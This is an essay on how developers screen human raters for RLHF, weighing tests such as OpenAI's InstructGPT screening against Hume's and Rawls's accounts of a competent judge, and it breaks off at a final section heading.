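# Screening tests for AI raters and what they show about moral competence

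## How raters' judgments train a language model, and who selects the raters

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its developers first train it on very large collections of text. The model then writes fluently but tends to reproduce whatever that text contained, including harmful and biased speech, as Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Developers therefore have people judge the model's answers, then train it further to fit those judgments. The best-known method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

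Raters are people paid to compare, score or write answers, many of them as contractors. Researchers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Some developers accept only candidates who pass a screening test before starting work.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to follow instructions better, producing a model called InstructGPT. The training method began with simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it for models that summarize text. With InstructGPT, the company applied it to almost anything a customer might ask. Raters first wrote good answers to prompts (the text that a user types) for the model to imitate, which gave a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked the model's own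 answers to about 33,000 prompts.

Raters use moral judgment when they rank a model's answers. Suppose a woman asks for a letter that will persuade her forgetful father to sign his house over to her before her brother hears of it. Answer A is a warm, effective letter. Answer B declines to help with the secrecy, warns that her father may not understand what he is signing, and offers to draft a note proposing a family meeting with a lawyer. The right ranking depends partly on the rater's instructions. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user first while they were producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious rater could rank A higher under the first instruction and B higher under the second.

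The ranking then goes into a reward model, a second model whose only job is to give any answer a number. The developer adjusts it until the numbers predict the raters' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose the scores are 1 for A and 0 for B. The formula gives B a 27% chance of being chosen. If the rater chooses B, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.27, about 1.31. If she chooses A, the penalty is about 0.31. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty, so choosing B raises B's score relative to A's, along with the scores of answers that resemble B. OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 such pairs.

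In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. No person rates answers in this step, and OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The rater who preferred B has therefore helped shape how the model responds to requests she never saw. Some developers now skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimization, but the comparisons still have to be collected.

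The reward model predicts its raters' choices imperfectly. OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time, and the choices of raters in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The reward model also receives raters' rankings without their reasons. One rater may prefer B out of concern for the father and another because B is longer, but both give the model the same ranking. OpenAI did ask raters to mark whether an answer "gives harmful advice" or "expresses moral judgment", among other things. But Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' published documents, found no mention of any special use of those marks in training the reward model.

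A small group of raters can have a large effect on a model this way. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. Yet raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

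### The points at which developers select people

Selection starts with recruitment, which developers often leave to a data vendor, a firm that finds, tests and manages raters. OpenAI found its raters through Upwork and Scale AI. Recruits may then take a screening test, and those who pass get some training. For InstructGPT, this consisted of an onboarding process, detailed written instructions and a shared chat room where researchers answered questions. Once work begins, the developer or vendor can monitor raters and remove them. In September 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools, and agencies with more than 10,000 contractors were auditing staff for such shortcuts. A developer can also discard ratings without removing the rater. In its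 2022 project, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference.

To select raters on performance, a developer needs a standard, and Coyne names two in common use. One is an answer key, which the developer's own staff usually write. The other is agreement among the raters themselves. With either standard, the result is often an agreement rate, the share of items on which two people, or a person and the key, give the same answer. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for two people choosing at random between two options.

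Psychologists and examiners judge a test by its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or another person marks it. Validity is the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. A restaurant that hired cooks by a spelling test would have a very reliable procedure, since any two markers would reach the same score, but it would learn almost nothing about how well the candidates cook. Anyone marking a moral screening test with a fixed answer key will also reach the same score, but whether a high score reflects good moral judgment depends on what the key contains and how candidates arrive at their answers.

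Developers have published little even on reliability, the easier of the two to check. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for AI in mental health, cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most of the methods sections gave no agreement statistics. The study concludes that the assumption that raters are reliable enough is "implicit rather than tested".

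### What AI judges have taken over

Language models now do part of the rating. In the approach Anthropic named Constitutional AI, people write principles, a model produces answers that follow them, and the developer trains on the contrast between those answers and unguided ones. Meta acknowledged in its 2024 Llama 3 report that models had generated most of its training data, and Chalkidis thinks this is now true across the field.

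All developers probably still use human ratings, but outsiders cannot work out in what proportion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people, says that developers now train on synthetic data derived from written specifications and constitutions, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF, with little transparency about the process. Both papers make these claims in passing, in background sections, and give no measurements to support them. The 2025 documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 do not mention whether or how the two companies used human ratings.

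People's role has changed, though. Many developers now use a rubric, a list of written criteria for a good answer, and have an AI judge score each answer against it. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small example that used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated, and a Google model as judge. The judge's score served directly as the training reward, and the judging cost about $12 in total. The average score during training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 before slipping back.

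Models can also draft the criteria, but less reliably. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, lists the usual faults of generated rubrics: they omit relevant considerations, combine separate ones, repeat themselves, and sometimes reward the wrong thing. As one remedy, *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a rubric writer and a judge in alternation, and rewards both for predicting which answer people preferred in earlier pairwise comparisons.

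*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language news feature from 凤凰网, follows an unemployed writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya, into a job with the data vendor Mercor. An AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé, and the job offer then required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. On her second, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions, which is close to what raters did in 2022. Hers is one worker's account, but it covers both this older kind of work and the newer kind she did first.

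People also check AI judges against human answers. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies how researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies computers and human language, report their use of human annotators. Twelve people read 41 papers and settled their disagreements by discussion to produce an answer key. The team then tested six language models against the key. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched it on 79.9% of entries, close to the 79.2% on which two people working independently had matched each other. The team used Gemini to read 1,603 further papers.

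The choice of people is still just as important, because their views become the criteria an AI judge applies. For the letter about the house, the judge will apply the criterion "does not help the user hide the transfer from her family" to every answer it scores, but only if the person who writes the criteria thinks to include it.

### What developers and researchers disclose about selection

Chalkidis searched the published documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired, selected and prepared its raters. As of September 2025, the documents contained little detail.

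| Model family | What the documents disclose about selecting raters |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 2022: about 40 contractors, with a screening test that looked mainly at agreement with the developers. GPT-4 and later: nothing further. |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2022: US crowdworkers, mainly those with a platform qualification and a high output; no filter on agreement. Claude 3 and 4: outside platforms engage and manage the workers. |
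| Llama (Meta) | 2023: a multi-step assessment of reading, writing and fit with Meta's guidelines. Llama 3 and 4: nothing further. |
| Gemini (Google) | Attention to demographic diversity in certain projects; no details of screening. |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing. |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing. |

Meta described its Llama assessment in connection with people who wrote sample answers, but did not specify in the documents whether those who compared answers took it too. Screening was never universal. Anthropic's researchers chose people more loosely, hoping this would bring diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd".

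Chalkidis offers several possible explanations for the later silence. Companies may be guarding a competitive edge, or they may have nothing new to say about human feedback. Their reports now concentrate on reasoning and other new abilities, and AI feedback has replaced some human feedback. The documents don't show which of these conjectures is right, and a company that doesn't mention screening may still do it.

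Academic papers disclose more, though unevenly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues extracted 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated where the annotators came from for 90.4% of the tasks, but reported any training for only 18.7%. Among crowdsourced tasks, the share with reported screening rose from roughly 52% in 2018–2021 (186 of 358) to 72% in 2022–2025 (341 of 476). Some of the screened tasks may have had mixed pools of annotators, which could bring the later figure down to about 59%, still higher than in the earlier period. As a share of all tasks, reported screening of crowdworkers fell from 24.3% to 17.9%, because crowdsourcing itself fell from 46.7% of tasks to 25.0% as researchers turned to students, experts and other specified groups.

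The rise is in reported screening, so some of it may reflect fuller reporting rather than more testing. The study also defined screening broadly. A typical example was a rule that admitted only workers with a 95% acceptance rate on earlier jobs, which selects people whose work satisfied previous clients but does not test their judgment, moral or otherwise. Most of these papers built datasets or evaluated models for research, so they are only indirect evidence of what companies do when they train commercial models.

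The fullest published procedures for choosing the raters of a commercial model date from 2022 and 2023. They are good evidence of how developers designed screening when raters mostly compared short answers, but weak evidence of what a writer of rubrics faces in 2026. Developers have said almost nowhere else in writing what they hoped to find in a rater. OpenAI wanted people "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups" and good at spotting harmful answers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the resulting model reflected the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the raters and the researchers, rather than any broader "human values". A candidate who passed had satisfied the company on a set of sensitive items, which leaves open what passing shows about a person's moral judgment.

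## What Hume and Rawls require of a competent judge

David Hume described a good judge of literature and art in 1757, and John Rawls described a good judge of moral disputes in 1951. Both philosophers tried to list the qualities of such a judge without first deciding what verdicts the judge should reach. Their lists are therefore useful for examining a test that marks people on their verdicts.

### Hume's true judge

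In *Of the Standard of Taste*, Hume argues that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of the few people fit to judge, whom he calls true judges. He thinks beauty is a feeling in the observer, not a property of the object, and a feeling cannot be false. It seems to follow that nobody's taste is better than anybody else's, yet most readers would find it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, as Milton's equal. Hume answers that certain qualities naturally please people whose faculties are in good order, and that most people's are not. A man with a fever, for example, does not trust his own palate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he wrote the essay in some haste but never altered its argument in twenty years of corrections.

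Hume also warns that people can agree on general moral terms and still disagree about particular conduct. Everyone praises justice and humanity, partly because the words themselves imply approval. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both admire prudence, but Homer's prudent Ulysses lies freely, often for no reason, while Fénelon's hero, the son of Ulysses, risks his life rather than depart from the truth. Hume concludes that there is very little merit in stating true general precepts. A candidate who agrees that an AI model should be honest and kind has likewise told the tester almost nothing. The tester will see how she differs from other people when she ranks particular answers, such as the two replies to the woman who wants her forgetful father to sign over his house before her brother hears of it.

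The most important trait of a true judge is delicacy, the ability to perceive every ingredient of a thing, even when the ingredients are faint or mixed together. Hume adds that the way to test a palate is with a blend in which every ingredient is faint, because strong flavors do not show whether the palate is good. Likewise, almost anyone would notice something wrong in a request for help with a murder. In the request about the house, the faint ingredients are the father's forgetfulness and the word "before".

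Delicacy improves with practice. A beginner's feeling about a work is confused, and she can at most say whether the whole is good or bad. With experience she can tell which part is at fault, in what way and how badly. Hume also wants the critic to go over the same work more than once, because a first reading comes with "a flutter or hurry of thought", and because some showy beauties please at first and then lose their appeal. Answer A, the warm and effective letter, might well please a rater less on a second reading than on the first.

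A judge also needs to have compared things of different quality, because she cannot say how good one is until she knows the range. A person who has never seen a better painting will admire even the coarsest one, since it has some bright color and some likeness to its subject.

A critic free from prejudice considers only the work itself, and does so from the right position. If a speech was written for a particular audience, she has to put herself in that audience's place. She also has to forget, as far as she can, any friendship or enmity with the author.

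The last trait is strong sense. Hume thinks taste requires reasoning, though reasoning is not part of taste. The critic has to hold all the parts of a work in mind to see whether they are consistent, and know what the work is for, since a speech should persuade and a history should instruct. Strong sense also keeps prejudice in check.

Hume's five requirements differ in kind. In *Not Circular*, a defense of Hume's essay, Windsor (2023) points out that only delicacy belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison are procedures for improving it, while strong sense and freedom from prejudice are general intellectual qualities that a person could show in any field. An examiner could look for practice in a work history and for good sense in an argument about almost anything, but delicacy is harder to establish.

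Hume admits that his list raises an embarrassing question about how to find these people and tell them from pretenders. He answers that it is at least a question of fact. People can argue from evidence about whether someone has good sense and a delicate imagination, as they can about any other disputed fact, even if they cannot do so about the beauty of a poem. He adds that people of delicate taste are easy to pick out in society by the soundness of their understanding. This method is of little use to a company hiring forty strangers through a website.

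### The key in the cask

Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of old wine from a good vintage. One said it was good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other said it was good except for a taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them, but when the cask was empty, there was an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

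The key was in the cask before anyone tasted the wine, regardless of what the tasters said, so finding it could prove the two kinsmen right even though the crowd had laughed at them. An agreement rate could not have done this, because the kinsmen named different faults and most of the company tasted neither. A wine merchant who selected tasters for their agreement with the company would have rejected both kinsmen.

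Hume adds that if nobody had ever emptied the cask, the kinsmen's taste would have been just as delicate, and only the proof would have been harder. So a person can have delicate taste even when there is no evidence of it. Similarly, a rater who marks a faint sign of manipulation that the developer's staff missed will lose the point even if she is right.

As Windsor notes, the key in the story confirms that the wine contained iron and leather, but something else has to connect those tastes with a judgment that they make the wine worse. The case of the house has the same gap. Suppose the father's doctor had already recorded that he could no longer understand a contract. That fact would vindicate a rater who sensed from the wording of the request that he was at risk, and it would be strong evidence about her perception. She would still have to judge how much the danger should count against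 the daughter's wish for help, though most people would then find that question easy.

For works of art, Hume relies on what he calls rules of art, which are general observations about what has pleased people in all countries and ages. In his account, a good critic can use such a rule against a bad critic. She states the rule and gives examples in which he feels its force. Then she shows him that it also applies to the work they disagree about, where he felt nothing. Hume says the bad critic must then conclude that the fault is his own.

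In Windsor's modern example, a man and a woman in the National Gallery in London are arguing about Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. She points out that the far hand of a disciple with outstretched arms is much too large, which he had not noticed. If this happens again and again, he has good reason to admit that her eye is better. But Windsor thinks Hume's "must" is too strong. A rule of art gives a reason that other reasons can defeat. In a cubist painting, for example, an outsized hand might not be a fault.

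### The charge of circularity

Critics of the essay have long called it circular. Peter Kivy, who is usually cited for this complaint, set it out in three steps in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (1967): good works of art are those that good critics approve, good critics are those who have the five qualities, and critics who have the five qualities are those who approve good works of art. If all three are definitions, a person who does not already know which works are good cannot find out who the good critics are, or vice versa. A developer would have the same problem if it called answers good because good raters preferred them, and called raters good because they preferred those answers.

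Kivy tried to break the circle by arguing that most of the five qualities can be identified without a list of good works. As Windsor reports the argument, only practice and comparison depend on such a list. Good sense and freedom from prejudice can be seen in other parts of a person's life. Kivy suggested that delicacy of taste is probably also present in people who have what Hume, in another essay, called delicacy of passion, a strong emotional responsiveness to the events of one's own life.

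Windsor accepts the part about good sense and prejudice but not the part about delicacy. Hume advised people with delicate passions to cultivate a taste for the arts as a consolation for their sorrows, which would be odd advice if they already had that taste. More importantly, people with delicate passions react strongly, but delicacy of taste consists in noticing things. This objection seems right, and it matters for choosing raters, because someone who is very upset by a cruel answer may still miss the cruelty in a polite one.

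Another defense, which Windsor attributes to the philosopher Jeffrey Wieand, is that the circle affects only our ability to recognize true judges. Their verdicts might still make things beautiful even if nobody could tell who they were. Windsor replies that such a standard would be useless in practice and that we would have no reason to believe in it.

His own solution is the test of time. Homer pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years ago, and still pleased Paris and London in Hume's day. Anyone can establish this from history without knowing who the true judges are. We can derive the rules of art from works that last, then use those rules to identify people with delicate taste, just as finding the key showed that the kinsmen had it. Practice and comparison also stop being a problem, because they require only plenty of varied works, including bad ones. The argument is no longer circular,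 because it runs from lasting works to rules to judges.

Kivy himself thought that escaping the circle led to a regress, because "good sense" praises a person as well as describing her, so somebody has to judge which sense is good, and somebody else has to judge that judge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recent interpreters have tended to see this regress as the problem, where earlier ones saw a circle. Windsor thinks that facts can stop the regress for good sense and for freedom from prejudice, but he concedes that Hume has no real argument for why these five qualities, and not others, make a good judge. Hume simply expects everyone to agree. The test of time is also less reliable than it sounds, since Caravaggio was out of favor from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Windsor's remedy is to allow many "worlds" of taste, each with its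 own standard and its own good judges. This is reasonable for art, where few people mind if lovers of dance music and lovers of opera have different experts.

Hume's true judges might also disagree with one another. He allows for differences in which nobody is at fault, such as when a reader prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Some scholars think his judges are ideal figures who would never disagree, and others think they are real people with ordinary leanings. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict is a standard because it includes these blameless differences, not because the judges agree. On that reading, a judge who differs from the others may be fully competent, and an examiner who sees only that she differed cannot tell whether the cause was dull perception or a different temperament.

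### From taste to morals

Hume did not sharply separate moral from aesthetic judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for him, both end in a feeling, and in both a person should first learn the facts and then take a general point of view instead of that of her own interest. Philosophers can therefore look for a moral counterpart to each of the five traits. A person with those counterparts would be better at telling when words such as "cruel" and "generous", which both describe and evaluate, apply. This would be knowledge only in a qualified sense, because Hume denied that anyone could have strict knowledge of moral distinctions.

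Delicacy, practice, comparison and good sense carry over fairly easily to moral judgment, but freedom from prejudice does not. Hume expects a critic to make allowances for foreign customs, and he thinks a reader who is shocked to find princesses fetching water has a false delicacy. But he refuses to make the same allowance for vice. He thinks an ancient poem is worse if it describes cruel conduct without condemning it, and that a man who is confident of his moral standard will not bend it "in complaisance to any writer whatsoever". So the moral judge has to drop her prejudices and keep her principles. Hume gives her no way to tell them apart, and his own contemptuous remarks on the Quran in the same essay suggest how hard it is to do this with one's own views.

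The confirmation carries over to morals even less well. Hume thought that Homer's heroes lacked humanity, even though the poetry had been admired for two thousand years, so passing the test of time did not vindicate its morals. A moral examiner can still plant a fact for candidates to find, as modern tests of perception do, and check who noticed it. But she has no equivalent of Homer's lasting reputation against which to check their judgments about what ought to follow from that fact.

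### Rawls's competent moral judge

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls started from a moral question, whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people whose interests conflict. He planned to describe a class of competent judges, collect their considered judgments on real cases, and then look for principles that would yield the same verdicts if someone applied them consistently. The principles could then help with cases that people found hard. The plan depends on choosing the judges well, since the principles have to match their judgments.

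Rawls asks for much less brilliance than Hume does. Hume's true judge is rare even in the most cultivated ages, while a competent moral judge needs only normal intelligence, because Rawls assumes that ordinary people have moral insight too. She must know what a person of average intelligence knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions, and she must know the particular facts of the case. A rater who reads the request about the house has the general knowledge but few of the particular facts. She does not know how forgetful the father is or why the brother must not find out. Even a rater who meets Rawls's standard in general may be unable to meet it here, because the task does not give her the facts.

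She must be reasonable, and Rawls gives four tests of that:

- She is willing to use the ordinary standards of evidence, which he calls the criteria of inductive logic, in deciding what to believe.
- Faced with a moral question, she looks for reasons for and against each possible course of action.
- She keeps an open mind, and will reconsider an opinion she already holds when someone gives her new evidence or reasons.
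- She knows, or tries to know, her own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings, and makes allowance for them without deciding that they are bound to win in the end.

Finally, she needs sympathetic knowledge of the human interests at stake, and the best source is her own life. A rater who has cared for a confused parent knows something about both the daughter's position and the father's. But nobody can have lived through everything, so Rawls also tests whether she can appreciate an unfamiliar interest by imagining it. She must find out what that interest means to the people who have it, rather than measure its worth by her own preferences. His third test is whether she can, and wants to, consider all the conflicting interests together and give each the care she would give it if it were her own. In the case of the house, she has to imagine being the daughter, the father and the absent brother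 in turn before she decides.

Rawls separately lists conditions on the circumstances of judgment. For example, the judge should have nothing to gain or lose by her decision.

### Why he would not define a judge by her verdicts

Rawls insists that a competent judge must not be defined by the verdicts the judge gives or the principles the judge applies, so this description leaves out what the judge decides. In his method, one reason to accept a moral principle is that competent judges seem to apply it without thinking about it. If judges counted as competent because they accepted the principle, their support would not be evidence for it.

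Suppose an investigator asks a hundred competent judges about a range of cases to test the principle that nobody should help hide a transfer of property from the owner's family. If she has admitted only judges who already object to such secrecy, she will find near-perfect support for the principle. She would have found the same support for the opposite principle by admitting only people with the opposite view, so the verdicts add no information beyond her admission rule.

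Rawls qualifies the ban by saying that it holds at least at the beginning of the inquiry. A developer might therefore reply that its guidelines are the finished principles and that it is only hiring people who can apply them. That could be a sensible way to hire. But before calling those people morally competent in Rawls's sense because they can apply the guidelines, the developer would have to show that judges it had chosen on other grounds had supported the guidelines.

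Rawls defines a competent judge only by characteristics that experience connects with coming to know things. Intelligence, knowledge and habits such as keeping an open mind help in any inquiry, and sympathetic imagination helps in moral inquiry in particular. People everywhere can have these characteristics, at least to some degree. He contrasts this with ideologies, which claim that some race, social class or institutional group has a monopoly on the truth about justice. They define competence by membership of that group, which has no known connection with coming to know anything.

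Rawls admits that his tests are vague and that nobody could classify some people with confidence. The regress that Kivy found in Hume also arises here, because "reasonable" is a word of praise as well as a description. Rawls makes it less serious by breaking the word into things an observer could look for, such as whether a person offers reasons on both sides, but someone still has to decide whether those reasons are good.

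### Whether competent judges would agree

Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, objects that people could meet all of these requirements and still disagree. Rawls handles disagreement by keeping only stable judgments, those that competent judges at other times and places have generally reached too. Alican thinks this test would keep little except what nearly everyone already believes, and would exclude the liberal principles of justice that Rawls claimed to derive. His test case is Athens in the time of Pericles, where people held that justice allowed and even required class distinctions. Rawls cannot exclude those Athenians because he dislikes their conclusion, since he would then be choosing judges by their verdicts.

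Rawls has an answer in this case. An examiner could ask an Athenian slave owner what a slave's life is like and what the slave would want for his children, then ask slaves whether the owner was right. An owner who had never thought about it would fail the tests of sympathetic knowledge, and the examiner could exclude him without asking his opinion of slavery. Alican grants that arguments of this kind may work against particular opponents but denies that they will work against all of them. His better example is the disagreement among economists and lawmakers about whether a government should follow the principles of social welfare or of laissez-faire. A preference for either is no sign of ignorance, bias or lack of sympathy, and it is hard to see which of Rawls's tests would exclude one side.

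Some of Rawls's defenders have relied on agreement even more. Critics including Peter Singer, R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt attacked his use of intuition. Weissbord explains in *Rawlsian Relativism and Background Theories* that if they were right, Rawls's method would only check whether a set of beliefs is coherent, with no outside standard to judge it by. In *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, O'Neil replied that Rawls relies on judgments on which competent judges agree, not on intuitions as such, and that every moral argument must eventually appeal to some consensus. This is a fair reply to the charge that the method rests on one person's feelings, but it doesn't address Alican's worry that the consensus may be very thin.

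Alican's objection damages Rawls's procedure more than his definition of a competent judge. Rawls needed his judges to agree because he wanted to extract principles from their verdicts, and where they disagree he has no stable judgments to work from. But the definition doesn't require agreement. Two candidates might both meet it, think carefully about the father, the daughter and the brother, and rank the two answers differently. Their disagreement would be a reason to doubt that either ranking is certainly correct, but not to call either candidate incompetent.

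### What would count as evidence

An answer key can record either facts that anyone could check or the staff's opinion of which answer is better. A tester makes the first kind when she hides in a contract a clause that ends a father's right to live in his house, and notes where she put it. Only this kind resembles the key found in Hume's wine cask, which proved the tasters right. The table starts with Hume's five traits, from delicacy to strong sense, and continues with Rawls's requirements, from normal intelligence to equal care for every interest.

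| Trait | What would count as evidence of it | Could an answer key supply the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Delicacy | She picks out faint or mixed features that turn out to be there | Yes, if the key records checkable features. A key of staff opinions shows only that she notices what the staff noticed |
| Practice | A record of similar work, and more exact judgments after it than before | Not the record. Rising scores could also mean that she has learned the key |
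| Comparison | She knows a wide range of good and bad examples and can place a new one among them | Partly, for examples whose order nobody disputes |
| Freedom from prejudice | Her verdict stays the same when irrelevant details change, such as a name | Partly. Matched pairs of items can expose a bias, but not if the key's writers share it |
| Strong sense | She finds contradictions and sees whether the parts serve the purpose | Yes for plain errors of reasoning, less so for questions of purpose |
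| Normal intelligence | An ordinary score on an intelligence test | Yes |
| Knowledge of the world and of the case | Correct answers to factual questions | Yes |
| Respect for evidence | Her beliefs follow the strength of the evidence | Mostly, in exercises with a known solution |
| Looking for reasons on both sides | She states good reasons for and against before deciding | No. Someone has to read the reasons |
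| Open mind | She reconsiders when she hears a new argument, and can say why she did or did not change her view | No. It takes a second round of questions, and either verdict may be reasonable |
| Awareness of her own leanings | She can name them and describe how she allows for them | No |
| Direct experience of the interests at stake | Her life history | No |
| Imaginative grasp of unfamiliar interests | People who have the interest recognize her description of it | No. Those people have to judge it |
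| Equal care for every interest | Her account covers everyone affected, with similar attention to each | Partly. A key can list who is affected but cannot measure the care |

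## The four-part screening test used for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's raters would have to handle some requests about controversial or upsetting subjects, so OpenAI gave candidates a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues describe the test in a short appendix.

| Part | What the candidate did | Who set the standard | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marked which prompts and answers in a prepared set were sensitive | The researchers, who had labeled the set themselves | 75% agreement |
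| Ranking | Ranked several model answers to customers' prompts by overall quality | The researchers, who had labeled the same answers | 75% agreement |
| Writing | Wrote answers to a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuance | The researchers, who scored each answer from 1 to 7 | Average score of 6 |
| Self-assessment | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | The candidate | None |

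Ouyang and colleagues count a text as sensitive if it could "elicit strong negative feelings", for instance because it is toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. Only some of the texts in the flagging test were sensitive, so a candidate could also make mistakes by flagging texts that were not.

The researchers looked through anonymized results for people who had done well on all four parts. They admit that they "ultimately chose labelers subjectively", because the self-assessment has no right answers. A candidate who scored 73% on the flagging test may therefore have been hired while one who scored 80% was rejected. Hiding the names was a sensible guard against favoritism, but another team with the same results might have hired different people. OpenAI hired about 40 people, but Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many candidates took the test, so outsiders can't tell what share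 the company rejected. They also don't report how many items the test contained.

### What OpenAI wanted and what it scored

OpenAI wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at identifying potentially harmful answers. In the appendix, Ouyang and colleagues describe the goal slightly differently, as finding people who were very likely to detect and respond to sensitive content.

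Sensitive text is not necessarily harmful. A fair summary of the arguments about abortion law is sensitive by OpenAI's definition, because it is political and could upset people, but it need not harm anyone. The letter that persuades a forgetful father to sign over his house is harmful but may not seem sensitive. It is warm and polite, and a reader who missed the word "before" in the daughter's request would find nothing unpleasant in it. A researcher who noticed the word might well have felt angry and marked the letter as sensitive, so the definition doesn't exclude such cases. But OpenAI's examples, such as toxic and violent text, are mostly obvious from the wording.

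Early in the project, OpenAI asked raters whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but it dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. Raters instead marked more specific features, such as whether an answer contained violent content, insulted a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. One would expect this difficulty from Rawls's requirement that a judge know the facts of the case. Selecting better raters would not have removed it, since nobody had told them those facts.

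None of the three scored parts directly measured whether a candidate knew the preferences of different groups. OpenAI could have asked members of several groups which answers they preferred, then checked whether candidates could predict the results, but it used its own researchers' labels instead. It asked candidates about groups only in the self-assessment, which it did not score.

### Flagging: delicacy, within the limits of the researchers' own

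The flagging test comes closest to testing what Hume called delicacy, since the candidate had to notice something in a text. How much delicacy it required depends on the items. A text full of slurs would require little, and Ouyang and colleagues do not say how obvious their sensitive items were. Even if some were subtle, a candidate could earn credit only for noticing what the researchers had also noticed.

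The harmless items improved the test because they could expose what Hume calls false delicacy. A candidate who flagged a polite question about another religion's funerals as sensitive would probably have lost a point. However, an agreement rate counts needless flags and missed ones together, so two candidates with the same score may have made opposite mistakes.

Applying the definition also took some imagination, because someone who never minds an argument about politics still had to think about who would. Rawls required a similar imaginative grasp of unfamiliar interests, but in OpenAI's test the researchers decided what might upset other people.

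Coyne thinks the flagging test and the self-assessment fit badly with the rest of the procedure, because they suggest that OpenAI wanted independent evidence about what is sensitive. That seems right about the self-assessment. In the flagging test, though, candidates would have lost points wherever their own judgments differed from the researchers' labels.

### Ranking: a verdict without reasons

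In the ranking test, candidates ranked answers by overall quality, which mixes accuracy, usefulness, style and tact. Agreeing with the researchers is some evidence of knowledge and good sense when one answer is plainly false, but much weaker evidence when the answers differ mainly in style. Hume describes one critic who is very sensitive to faults and another who "pardons twenty absurdities and defects for one elevated or pathetic stroke". He regards such differences in temperament as innocent and thinks no standard can settle them, but OpenAI's test used the researchers' temperament as the standard.

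The test also recorded only how candidates ranked the answers, not their reasons. A candidate with enough practice to say which part of an answer was at fault, and how badly, could not show that skill.

Both agreement tests also broke Rawls's condition that a judge have nothing to gain by her decision. A candidate who wanted the job had good reason to rank first the answer she thought OpenAI preferred, even if she preferred another. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* also excludes judgments reached by consciously applying a set of principles, because they cannot be evidence for those principles. Ouyang and colleagues mention that the task on which they measured agreement came with detailed instructions. Following such instructions well is a useful skill in a rater, but it is quite different from making what Rawls called a considered judgment.

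### Writing: the most revealing part

A written answer can show qualities that are hard to see in a ranking, such as delicacy, sympathetic knowledge and care for everyone's interests. Suppose a candidate replied to the woman who wants her father's house by offering to draft a note proposing a family meeting with a lawyer. A marker could see that the candidate had noticed the father's condition, thought about the brother and still tried to help the daughter. The candidate might also think of something the researchers had not, and they could give her credit for it.

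The test's weakness is its marking. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain what earned a 7 or mention a second marker, so the reliability of the scores is unknown. A fluent writer may also have scored higher than a more thoughtful one with weaker English. And because OpenAI averaged the scores, a candidate could make up for one bad answer. With four prompts, scores of 7, 7, 7 and 3 average 6, so someone who had written the daughter her secret letter could still have reached the cutoff.

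Writing a good answer is also a different skill from choosing between two answers. InstructGPT's raters did both, so the test was relevant to their work. But a candidate who would never write a manipulative letter might still fail to recognize a skillful one.

### Self-assessment: a substitute for demographic selection

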